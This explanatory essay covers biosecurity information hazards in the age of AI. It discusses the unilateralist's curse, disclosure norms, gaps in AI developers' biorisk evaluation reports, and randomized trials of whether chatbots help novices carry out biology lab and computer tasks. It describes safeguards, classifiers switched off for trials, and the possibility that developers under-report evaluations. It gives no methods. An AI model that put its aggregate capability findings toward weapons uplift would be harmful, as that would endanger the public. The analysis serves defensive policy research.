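Connecting findings across papers is hard because there are so many possible combinations. A set of 200 papers contains 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. Nearly all are worthless, and no person could examine them all. A specialist relies on intuition about where to look, which is part of what an untrained attacker lacks.

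An AI system makes each part of this work easier. It can search several fields at once, explain one discipline's jargon in the language of another, and compare far more combinations than a person could. In 2018, Lewis and colleagues counted obscurity among the available protections, since authors could avoid pointing out a misuse or write in terms that mainly professionals would follow. They warned that this protection might not last as the scientific literature became more accessible. Now that anyone can ask a chatbot to explain a technical paper, jargon protects very little. A detail that was safe because few people would connect it with anything else may no longer be safe.

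Without a limit, this argument would justify hiding most of biology, since almost any fact could contribute to some harm. Lewis and colleagues limit it by asking whether a piece of information adds a significant capacity to do harm beyond what is already widely available. Most facts clearly do not, but the test is now harder to apply because "widely available" has to include whatever an AI system could assemble from public sources on request, which nobody has catalogued.

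A more awkward objection is that if an AI system can piece the details together, an attacker can use one too, and an author who withholds her own summary has protected nothing. The reply is that an attacker still has to ask the right question and recognise the right answer among wrong ones, and an expert's published summary does both for him. This reply relies on the sceptics' point that beginners can't tell good advice from bad, so it will weaken if models become more reliable. Safeguards on the AI systems would then matter more than an author's discretion.

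### The unilateralist's curse

Several people often hold the same finding, and any of them can release it. Bostrom and colleagues show that this leads to too much disclosure even when everyone means well, an effect they call the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose ten people hold the same hazardous finding. Publishing it would do more harm than good, but each of them has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and anyone who judges it safe will publish. Each person has a 90% chance of getting it right. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten get it right is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The chance that at least one of them publishes is therefore

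1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65, or 65%.

If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of making this mistake, the chance that at least one of them makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With twenty people it would be 88%. To bring it down to 10% for the original ten, each person would have to be wrong only about 1% of the time. This can happen without anyone being reckless, because the most optimistic person in the group decides for everyone, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

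Real experts don't err independently, because they attend the same conferences, read the same papers and may rely on the same consultant's assessment. If all ten rely on one assessment and it is wrong 10% of the time, either everyone misjudges the finding or nobody does, and the chance of publication stays at 10%. Most groups probably fall between full independence and full dependence. Suppose half of all hazardous findings look harmless and the other half look alarming. Each person has a 19% chance of misjudging a finding that looks harmless and a 1% chance of misjudging one that looks alarming. The average is still 10%, but the chance that at least one person publishes is about 49%.

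The same three cases give very different results if the ten agree to publish only when at least six of them think it safe.

| How the errors are related | Anyone may publish | Six of ten must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 65% | 0.015% |
| Partly shared | 49% | 0.24% |
| Fully shared | 10% | 10% |

Correlated errors thus reduce the danger from a lone optimist, but they also make consulting colleagues less useful. A vote almost eliminates the mistake when errors are independent, but it doesn't help when everyone shares the same error. The group may then feel reassured by an agreement that reflects only one opinion. A commenter on the online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes a similar point about followers who take their views from a single guru.

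A shared bias towards optimism is worse than either. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the argument, says in a footnote that if people typically overestimate the value of acting, even one person may be likely to go ahead wrongly. If each of the ten had a 30% chance of error, with errors otherwise independent, the chance that at least one would publish would be 97%.

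Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They could pool their reasoning, although discussing a hazardous finding may spread it. They could discount their own enthusiasm, because their judgement makes a difference only when everyone else has decided against acting. Or they could keep their opinion but let a vote or an institution decide whether to act.

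The publication of the horsepox work may be an example of the curse, a possibility Lewis (2018) raised in *Horsepox synthesis*. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), two leading journals rejected the write-up before a third published it. Journals turn papers down for many reasons, so the rejections don't prove that anyone thought the paper too dangerous. But the case shows that one editor's refusal does little to stop publication when an author can submit to another journal.

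The main objection to the principle is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. The 2013 paper conceded that the principle might even have required Galileo to stop. Building on such concessions, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, from loyalty to punishment, and that another rule against acting alone would mostly slow progress.

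Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones. They also suggest that the imagined vote could include people outside the group, such as the public in Ellsberg's case. And if earlier generations were too deferential, the curse may have helped them by offsetting their deference, but it may not help scientists who now win prizes for being first.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that the curse matters less where society already has protection. A chemist who is too optimistic about a new drug does little harm, because later trials are meant to catch the error. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he named future AI as an example of all three. A finding about AI and pandemic pathogens plausibly fits his description. He also makes an exception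 for weapons technology, but thinks well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor there. That may be true of people who know they are handling weapons information, but it is less convincing for someone who believes she is only issuing a warning.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also applies, with the same mathematics, when any one person can block an action, though advocates of secrecy mention this less often. If a useful warning needs ten signatures, and each signatory has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it too dangerous, the chance that somebody blocks it is again 65%. A government department where every office can veto a release should therefore expect to suppress useful warnings. The model supports deciding as a group but gives no general reason to prefer silence.

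### Law, sources, norms and blame

People often withhold details for reasons that have little to do with how much the details would help an attacker. One person can have several reasons at once, and outsiders can rarely tell which ones explain the decision.

The clearest reason for keeping details back is legal. An official who reveals classified information may face prosecution, whatever she thinks of the risk. Ordinary science is mostly free of such restrictions. In 1985 the US government decided that fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and Germany's constitution protects freedom of research. Lewis and colleagues describe classification and export controls as the main exceptions, and note that critics consider both a poor fit for biology. The Dutch government tried to apply export controls to influenza research.

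Legal categories are also a crude guide to danger. Under the 2014 American policy that Lewis and colleagues discuss, research came under special oversight only if it belonged to one of seven types of experiment and also used an organism on a set list. Dangerous work could meet neither condition. The reply is that people need to know in advance what the rules cover, and a rule about anything hazardous would be too vague to tell them. An official who ignores classification because she judges a fact harmless is also in the same position as the ten people with the finding.

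Intelligence services withhold details to protect their sources. A fact that is useless to a weapon-maker may still reveal that somebody inside a group is talking, or that an agency can read the group's messages. An AI company has a similar reason to be vague about how it caught a user, since the details would teach other users what to avoid. But the same secrecy can also conceal a weak or mistaken case. Letting a trusted outsider with security clearance examine the evidence partly solves this problem, though the public then has to rely on the outsider's word.

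Scientists also follow professional norms that have no legal force. After two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could aid weapons development, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused and to take outside advice. In 1974 American microbiologists paused a line of DNA research until a conference the following year could agree on safety guidelines. But scientists also have career reasons to publish. Lewis and colleagues observe that universities seldom grant tenure for unpublished papers, and that funders increasingly require scientists to make their data public, although some funders also have policies on dual-use research.

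Norms bind only people who accept them, but they can still help. In the example with independent errors, if five of the ten promised never to publish alone, the chance of a release would fall from 65% to 41%.

Fear of blame is the hardest motive to detect, because it produces the same behaviour as prudence. If an official releases a detail and an attack follows, investigators can trace it to her, but probably nobody will ever connect a hospital's lack of a treatment to a detail she withheld. Bostrom notes that able researchers may also avoid a subject to protect their reputations, because it attracts cranks. A scientist may also gain by keeping rivals away from a discovery. Lewis and colleagues quote a commentary on the botulinum case whose author called it unethical to impede competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons.

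Crawford and colleagues complain that calling something an "info hazard" can end a discussion without any explanation, since the explanation might be hazardous too. But a hazard can be real even if the person warning of it has bad motives, and a frightened official may be right to keep quiet. If the official also refuses a confidential review by a qualified expert, that suggests a fear of embarrassment rather than misuse, because such a review carries little risk of misuse.

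## The case for saying more in public

A confidential review helps only the people who take part in it. It might satisfy the minister's adviser, but it would do nothing for the hospitals, laboratories and companies that would have to prevent an attack or cope with one. Advocates of openness argue that these organisations can't prepare for a threat nobody has told them about.

Companies that make DNA to order are the clearest example. Their staff have to judge whether an order could contribute to a weapon, and they can ask the government for help. In *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, one biosecurity specialist complained that the government tells these companies about only some of the sequences it considers dangerous, for fear of creating an information hazard. Staff could therefore fill an order without knowing that officials consider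 the sequence dangerous. The specialist called this probably the leading argument against the whole idea of information hazards.

This is a strong argument for trusting the companies but a weaker one for telling everyone, because an attacker could also use a public list of everything a government fears. Readers discussed this problem in the comments on *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, an essay by Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who moved into biosecurity. Some wanted a database open only to DNA providers. Others pointed to cryptographic screening, which checks an order against a list of hazards without revealing the list to the company.

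Other defenders are harder to identify in advance. In 2001, Australian scientists published an experiment on a mouse virus. Some experts thought the paper helped defenders by showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough against smallpox. According to Lewis and colleagues, it prompted work on drugs. The Australian government favoured publication largely because another laboratory might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without foreseeing the result. Nobody could have listed the drug developers and unsuspecting laboratories that needed to know.

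Some repairs also need public money, and a minister will find it hard to defend spending on a weakness that nobody is willing to describe. Another of the specialists had publicised the risks of the horsepox work because the threat was getting too little attention and governments could do something about it.

### What biosecurity specialists told 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours spoke to more than a dozen specialists and published eleven answers on information hazards. The group included national policymakers, foundation grantmakers, and researchers in universities and companies. All were at least mid-career, and only some identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Anonymity let them criticise colleagues, and several did. The organisation chose people it trusted, and the interviews were almost a year old when it published them, so the collection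 shows the range of opinion better than how common each opinion is.

Roughly speaking, four of the eleven wanted more openness, two stressed restraint and five fell in between. The bluntest critic of secrecy thought excessive care was currently a much bigger problem than carelessness, and was generally unimpressed by the secrets colleagues had shared. This person still keeps those secrets to remain cooperative and trustworthy, which is roughly what the remedy for the unilateralist's curse would require.

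On the other side, one specialist recalled that in the early 1940s even the possibility of an atomic bomb was among the most closely guarded secrets. This person would disclose information publicly only when there was no other way to reach the intended audience, and didn't want biosecurity to become a popular movement. Another was irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write a second one explaining exactly how to misuse it, but was also irritated when people couldn't discuss important issues. This specialist noted that governments often keep quiet about suspected weapons programmes for diplomatic reasons that have little to do with information hazards.

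Much of the disagreement is about who the attackers are. The specialist who publicised the horsepox work argued that an adversary able to exploit new biotechnology can already read the literature, while anyone who learns something from a warning probably lacks the skill to use it. This leaves out people who are capable enough to apply a finding but couldn't have made it themselves, a group that Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) call the "Goldilocks zone" in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. If AI systems help people apply what they read, more people will fall into this zone. One of the more neutral specialists thought much of the concern would be overblown if malicious people were rare or unlikely to try very hard, but admitted to having no good numbers on this.

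They also disagreed about what tempts people to try. The specialist who cited the atomic bomb thought that simply acknowledging that mass harm is possible may be the most dangerous disclosure. The one who complained about DNA orders blamed exciting stories about killing a billion people from a garage, and thought an honest account of the expense, the obstacles and the likelihood of arrest would deter people. Al-Qaeda's interest in anthrax, which followed public warnings by American officials, fits either view, because nobody knows whether a more sober warning would have discouraged the group.

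### How reticence feeds on itself

Secrecy especially hinders people entering the field. One specialist told 80,000 Hours that even defining the problem had been surprisingly difficult because colleagues wouldn't spell it out. Another said that people can't set priorities without knowing in detail what their job is, and that this problem is worse for junior staff.

A field can become steadily more secretive without anyone deciding that it should. A newcomer who doesn't know what she can safely say will sensibly copy the most cautious person around her, and the next newcomer may then copy her. Saying too little rarely gets anyone into trouble, but one careless remark could lose someone the trust of the people who share information and award grants.

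Junior people then tend to work on the few ideas they know senior people approve of. If the senior people have misjudged a threat, nobody below them has enough information to notice. Everyone then shares the same error, which is what made voting useless in the example of ten people with one finding. Secrecy can also put outsiders off. The specialist who had struggled to define the problem said that it leads to resentment and some ridicule, and makes people doubt whether the danger is real.

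The bluntest critic went further and said that a few people had used concern about information hazards to gain a great deal of power in biosecurity. According to the critic, these people made too many mistakes to deserve that much trust, at least where the critic knew enough to check their reasoning. This is a serious charge, but readers can't check it because it is one anonymous person's opinion of unnamed colleagues.

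Defenders of restraint can reply that clear rules would solve much of this, since people who know what is off limits can talk freely about everything else. A specialist working in government said that researchers on government contracts have a guide for deciding when to classify a new vulnerability, while academics who stumble on one have no equivalent and no obvious person to tell. But even good rules would not let a newcomer test an argument that depends on a secret, and the estimates that matter most for setting priorities may well depend on secrets.

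### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Companies have reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down, and outsiders can't correct them without evidence. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that a developer can avoid the inconvenience of extra safeguards by testing or reporting too little. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist instead accuses the company of making strong claims about biological risk on poor public evidence, and fears that regulation will hold back useful research. The essay is a polemic, and its author shows no sign of having seen the company's private evidence. But readers who suspect the biologist is wrong can't check, because they can't see that evidence either.

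Ho and Berg reviewed what eight AI developers had published about their biological tests. As far as they could tell in June 2025, four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) hadn't disclosed whether they had run any. Anthropic had published the most, but even its reports were hard to interpret. In one trial, people using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that score, or 125%. The scale may have gone above 100%, but the company didn't say. An attacker would gain nothing from learning a test's maximum score, so Ho and Berg doubted that information hazards explained all of the omissions. They still thought Anthropic's precautionary safeguards were largely justified.

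In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three companies' model reports from spring 2025 with the *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) checklist for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. For each of eight items on the 23-item checklist, at least one report fully met the standard. For each of another eight, at least one report partly met it, but none did so fully. No report met the other seven. None of the three companies gave an example question, fully described how testers had drawn out the model's best performance, or said what result would have changed its conclusion.

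Some reports omitted figures that would have affected a reader's conclusions but would not have helped anyone in a laboratory. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat them on three tests and was plausibly level on the other three, although on one test the experts had answered a harder version. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, the same as the older o1, so the newer model appeared no better. On a harder version that the test's makers later recommended, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

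These models are old now and reporting may have improved, but outsiders now need more information than they did then. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticised OpenAI for saying, without explaining how it knew, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. At that time the companies still maintained that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities. By August 2025, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all accepted that their most powerful models might have them. If they do, the public's safety depends on how well these companies block dangerous answers and prevent theft of the models. Outsiders who can't examine the evidence on those safeguards have to trust the companies that sell the models.

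AI companies now also make public claims about other people's work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked several scientists. It withheld their names to protect legitimate research but shared its findings with government authorities and other AI organisations (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz said it was impossible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme (quoted in Wain-Hobson, *Anthropic Park 2*).

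### The comparison with computer security

People who want more openness often point to computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program typically tells the company that makes it, waits perhaps 90 days for a fix and then publishes the details. Kaufman thinks this practice has been very good for computer security. It encourages companies to fix their products promptly and teaches other programmers what to avoid.

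In 2019, OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 models, early text generators, because it feared misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how AI researchers who criticized the delay borrowed an argument from computer security, that attackers would build their own versions anyway and defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students reproduced the model, partly to show that withholding it was futile.

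Publishing software flaws works well because a repair often takes only weeks, removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw unaided, so silence protects less than it seems to. The time needed for the repair matters most. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have a 1% chance of exploiting a secret weakness in any given month, and that publishing it raises the chance to 5% until somebody fixes it. Over five years, the expected number of attacks would be:

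| Policy | Repair takes 1 month | Repair takes 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody, so nobody repairs it | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Publish at once | 0.05 | 2.40 |
| Tell only those who can repair it | 0.01 | 0.48 |

With these numbers, publishing is better than silence only if the repair takes less than a year. Telling only the repairers looks best in both cases, but only if they act and nobody leaks. Software companies used to ignore private warnings, so researchers set a deadline after which they would publish. In biology, it may also be unclear who could find a repair. If publishing brought in enough of these people to cut the repair time from four years to nine months, it would lead to slightly fewer expected attacks than confidential sharing (0.45 against 0.48).

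According to Kaufman, biology usually belongs in the right-hand column because there is no vendor to notify, a specific fix can take years, a general one may not exist, and protecting people in the meantime could be extremely expensive. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and that HIV still has no vaccine. They also describe how, in 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace locks by hand in buildings all over the world.

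Kaufman regrets this caution, because people could move faster if they could openly discuss what worries them most, but he thinks the current level is about right. He had worked in biosecurity for only about a year when he wrote that. Shevlane and Dafoe reach a compatible view more systematically, though they deliberately leave out the benefits of openness unrelated to security. They also reject the excuse that someone else will publish soon anyway, and suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

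Biological attacks are also much rarer than attacks on software. Criminals probe software constantly, so most flaws come to light and defenders get plenty of practice, usually with financial losses rather than deaths. Because biological attacks are rare, keeping quiet may protect a biological weakness for longer, but defenders may not discover how unprepared they are until a serious attack.

The comparison holds best where the biological defence is software. In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi describe a consortium founded in 2024 whose members respond together when researchers find weaknesses in the programs that screen DNA orders. Its data-sharing agreements are based on standard cybersecurity practice. But these weaknesses often result from changes in biological understanding or problems in public databases,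 so they tend to affect several tools at once. A weakness would therefore not be safe to publish just because one supplier had fixed it.

Safeguards on AI models are similar up to a point. A company can retrain the classifier that blocks dangerous answers in its own service, so it makes sense to delay publication briefly to allow time for that. But the company can't update copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

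### What advocates of openness want published

Both sides ask for less than their opponents sometimes suggest. In February 2026, more than 100 researchers proposed in the journal Science that access to biological data be limited. As Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reported, they wanted most data to stay open and governments to restrict only a small amount of new and sensitive pathogen data, much as governments already restrict health records. Legitimate researchers would still have access, including those in poorer countries. One author, Jassi Pannu, acknowledged that no expert-backed framework yet identifies which datasets pose meaningful risks, so it isn't clear how much data would be restricted.

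Few advocates of openness want anyone to publish methods. One specialist who told 80,000 Hours that people have to talk about biological threats also warned against giving away recipes or very specific ideas. Peppin and colleagues want scientists to scrutinise the claims and the evidence behind them, which scientists can do without a protocol for making a weapon. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have to redact example questions. When a company left out sensitive details, they still counted the item as met if a third party had vouched for it.

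Companies can also describe a dangerous test without publishing it. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta keeps its riskiest biological tests private but explains that they cover work that applies directly to harmful biological agents or to stand-ins chosen for them. It also acknowledges that its tests don't cover every ability that could matter in practice. Readers learn what kind of evidence exists and where it is incomplete, but not whether the tests were well made.

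Shevlane and Dafoe's example of nuclear weapons helps explain why defenders can often manage without knowing how a weapon is made. Someone designing a shelter needs to know the size of the explosion and the danger from fallout, but has no use for a blueprint of a uranium centrifuge. Similarly, a hospital planner needs to know how likely an attack is and how many patients to expect, no matter who made the weapon or how.

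In biology, information that helps defenders can also help attackers. Lewis and colleagues point out that knowing which mutations to look for helps health officials monitor bird flu, but could also help someone trying to make a more dangerous strain. Withholding that information hinders an attacker but also makes a natural outbreak harder to spot. Scientists developing a treatment may need similar detail. These are good reasons to share the information with particular specialists, but not with the general public.

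Defenders of restraint can still reasonably object that even a result published without its methods may be an idea hazard. The objection is strongest when an AI system's ability is new and nobody outside the company suspects it. It is weaker once developers have publicly accepted that their models might help with biological weapons, because an attacker then learns little more from a careful measurement, while a health ministry still needs it to decide how much to spend.

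The researcher who wrote to the minister could probably answer most of his adviser's questions on these terms. Without naming the step, she could publish how many beginners succeeded with the agent, how many succeeded with only a search engine, and how uncertain the difference was. If an independent reviewer had checked the full record, the adviser would not have to rely only on her account.

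## Do chatbots help untrained people? The trials

Researchers have published trials that gave some people a chatbot and others only the internet, then compared their results on the same tasks. So far, untrained people with a chatbot have answered far more biology questions correctly, but in the largest laboratory trial they completed the work about as rarely as people without one.

### Early studies of written plans

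The first controlled studies tested planning, which volunteers could do safely at a desk. In one, published in January 2024, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, gave them all internet access and some of them GPT-4 as well, and scored their answers to questions about creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, meaning differences of that size could easily arise by chance.

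RAND published the results of a red-team exercise the same month. Its 36 participants played the attackers, working in small teams to plan a biological attack, and some teams had one of two chatbots. Teams with one chatbot scored slightly worse than those with only the internet, and teams with the other scored slightly better, but chance could explain both differences. RAND's teams used public models that sometimes refused to answer, whereas OpenAI gave its participants a research version with fewer restrictions.

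By 2025 the planning results looked different. Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, while those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Trials like this involved only eight to ten people, so the ratio is very uncertain, but Anthropic gave the result as one reason for putting stricter safeguards on the model. A higher score didn't mean a usable plan. In a trial of an older Claude model earlier that year, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

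Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has since reported a clearer gain among experts. Biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

The models have plainly become better planning assistants since 2023, but a graded document can't show whether its author could carry out the work.

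### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, an American research non-profit, recruited 153 people around Boston to attempt five basic tasks in a real laboratory over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Three core tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked with a virus that can't reproduce by itself.

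An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the trial's scientific report, describes deliberately hard conditions. Participants received only safety training and, before the random assignment, four hours of training in how to use chatbots. They were given only a goal for each task, so they had to find their own instructions and choose materials from a list that included things they didn't need. They could try again as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions.

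The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Filters blocked AI tools for the internet group, which could read online forums but not post questions. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from. They had registered their main measure of success in advance, so they couldn't pick a more favorable one afterwards. They lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial, but before they learned who had been in which group.

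Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site's figures for the individual tasks are more favourable to AI.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
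| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The largest difference was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, a statistically significant difference. This is the trial's best evidence that chatbots helped people complete a task. But it is one of many comparisons, and limiting it to people with high attendance partly undoes the random assignment, because people's progress may have affected whether they kept attending.

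Growing cells involves keeping them free of contamination and judging their health by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the beginners in the internet group managed it with videos and web pages. This supports Brent and McKelvey's claim that people can learn such skills without a teacher, but it doesn't suggest that AI plays a special role.

Because so few people finished, the researchers later fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks. They estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have modestly hindered beginners, made no difference or more than doubled their chance of success. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 85%. The researchers chose this analysis after the main one was inconclusive, so it deserves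 less weight than a planned one.

They also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group had completed the step. (Active Site's shorter summary gives 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps come in sequence. More of the AI group started the tasks, and a group with more starters will tend to be ahead at every later step. Still, getting started is hard for a beginner, and chatbots seem to have made it easier.

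### Why the trial could have missed a doubling

The organisers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With 75 people in each group, they would very probably have detected a gap that wide. But the work was much harder than expected, and only nine of the 153 participants finished.

Suppose AI really doubles a beginner's chance of success, from 6% to 12%. In two groups of 76, about 4.6 people would succeed without AI and 9.1 with it, an average gap of 6 percentage points. Luck would make the gap larger in some trials and smaller in others. The typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is

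√(0.06 × 0.94/76 + 0.12 × 0.88/76) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 percentage points. By the usual standard for a test that looks only for an improvement, researchers call a result significant if the gap is at least 1.645 standard errors, which here is about 7.6 points. That is nearly six people, while the doubling produces an average gap of four or five. A trial would have to be somewhat lucky to detect it, and that would happen only about 36% of the time. The researchers' own calculation gave the same figure for a doubling of the odds, which is a slightly smaller effect. To detect a true doubling 80% of the time, they would have needed about 280 people in each group.

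So the absence of a significant benefit is weak evidence against a doubling. The direction of the result is better evidence, because if AI doubled success, its users would finish behind the internet group in about 7% of trials this size. The AI group had four successes and the internet group had five, which is an unlikely result of a doubling but not unlikely enough to rule one out. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so a tripling is hard to reconcile with the data.

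The successes also came from a few unusually capable people. If success on each task had been independent, the rates in the table imply that about 1% of the internet group and 2% of the AI group would have completed all three core tasks. The real figures were several times higher, presumably because people who were good at one task tended to be good at the others. Random assignment might easily have put one or two more such people in one group than in the other, which would have been enough to reverse the result.

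The trial's results surprised people. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict them. The median predictions were 12% success with the internet and 27% with AI. The 17 virologists in the group were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, perhaps because specialists forget how hard their routine work is for a beginner. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, came closest at 8% and 16%. With groups this small, the ranking could be partly luck.

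Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause a very large outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the forecasters imagined a later trial in which 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median rose to 0.7%. They evidently thought a fivefold gain in beginners' laboratory success would only about double the risk, which makes sense if most of the risk comes from accidents, experts and states, or if attackers would still face other obstacles.

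### Bad advice or unpractised hands

Beginners with a chatbot may fail because they lack manual skill or because the chatbot has misled them. A better model could fix the second problem without doing much about the first. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a joint analysis by RAND and SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation. The analysts read the AI group's chatbot conversations and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on one step of the DNA task that participants could do entirely on a computer, which was choosing the right parts and method before they began any practical work.

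In the original data, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials asked for the correct parts, but only 12 completed the task. That looks like strong evidence that people knew what to do but lacked the manual skill to do it.

But many of the 56 had asked for several parts, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues looked instead at what each person did in their last attempt. By that measure, 27 of the 60 had used the wrong parts, and another four had the right parts but the wrong method. That left only 29 with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the 21% that the original coding implied.

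If everyone who requested materials had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 people, or 32% of the AI group, would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can tell how the others would have done with a sound plan.

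Their analysis is consistent with both explanations. Seventeen people had a workable plan and still failed, so practical difficulty did stop some of them. Another 31 never had a workable plan, so they would have failed whatever their manual skill. The trial's own researchers had noticed that models often gave wrong answers on this task. They also found that people with access to 2025 chatbots asked for materials sooner than the internet group but chose the right ones about as often.

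Some of the missing knowledge was explicit, and the models got it wrong. This weakens a common reading of the trial, that it proved the strength of tacit knowledge. But the notebooks support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that beginners can't recognise bad advice.

### A pilot at Los Alamos and a study on computers

Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government weapons laboratory, ran a much smaller trial with ten of its own employees, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes their task, a common and harmless procedure that took about three days. Five people had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one person without it.

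If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still turn up about 26% of the time, so the gap alone is hardly evidence of anything. Everyone who failed could try again, and four of the five people in the AI group succeeded within two attempts. The paper gives a total of three successes for the internet group, but its results for the two attempts add up to two. An expert also helped people who were stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret because some of that help may have replaced help from AI.

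The researchers' observations are more useful than the score. In early sessions, they used a voice and video version of ChatGPT. It kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none, and volunteers found the audio and video distracting. The later text version no longer made the button error, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that trials like this shouldn't aim for statistical significance. They think people vary too much, and that researchers would learn more by recording exactly where AI helps or misleads someone. The transcript analysis of the Active Site trial is a good argument for their approach, since it revealed something that the success rates didn't show. But researchers still need numbers, and they can't get them from ten carefully observed volunteers.

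AI looks much more helpful when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people without biological expertise problems from eight sets of biology tests. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest problems, and those with AI could compare answers from several models.

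Zhang and colleagues report that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure appears to be an odds ratio, which makes the difference look larger to most readers than it was. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it, roughly three and a half times as high, and participants with AI still got about five questions in six wrong on average.

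The effect is still large, and it appeared on seven of the eight sets of tests. On a test of practical virology questions, beginners scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while expert virologists scored 22%. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison doesn't show that a chatbot makes a beginner as capable as a virologist. The written test results also come from just ten people, who each answered many questions.

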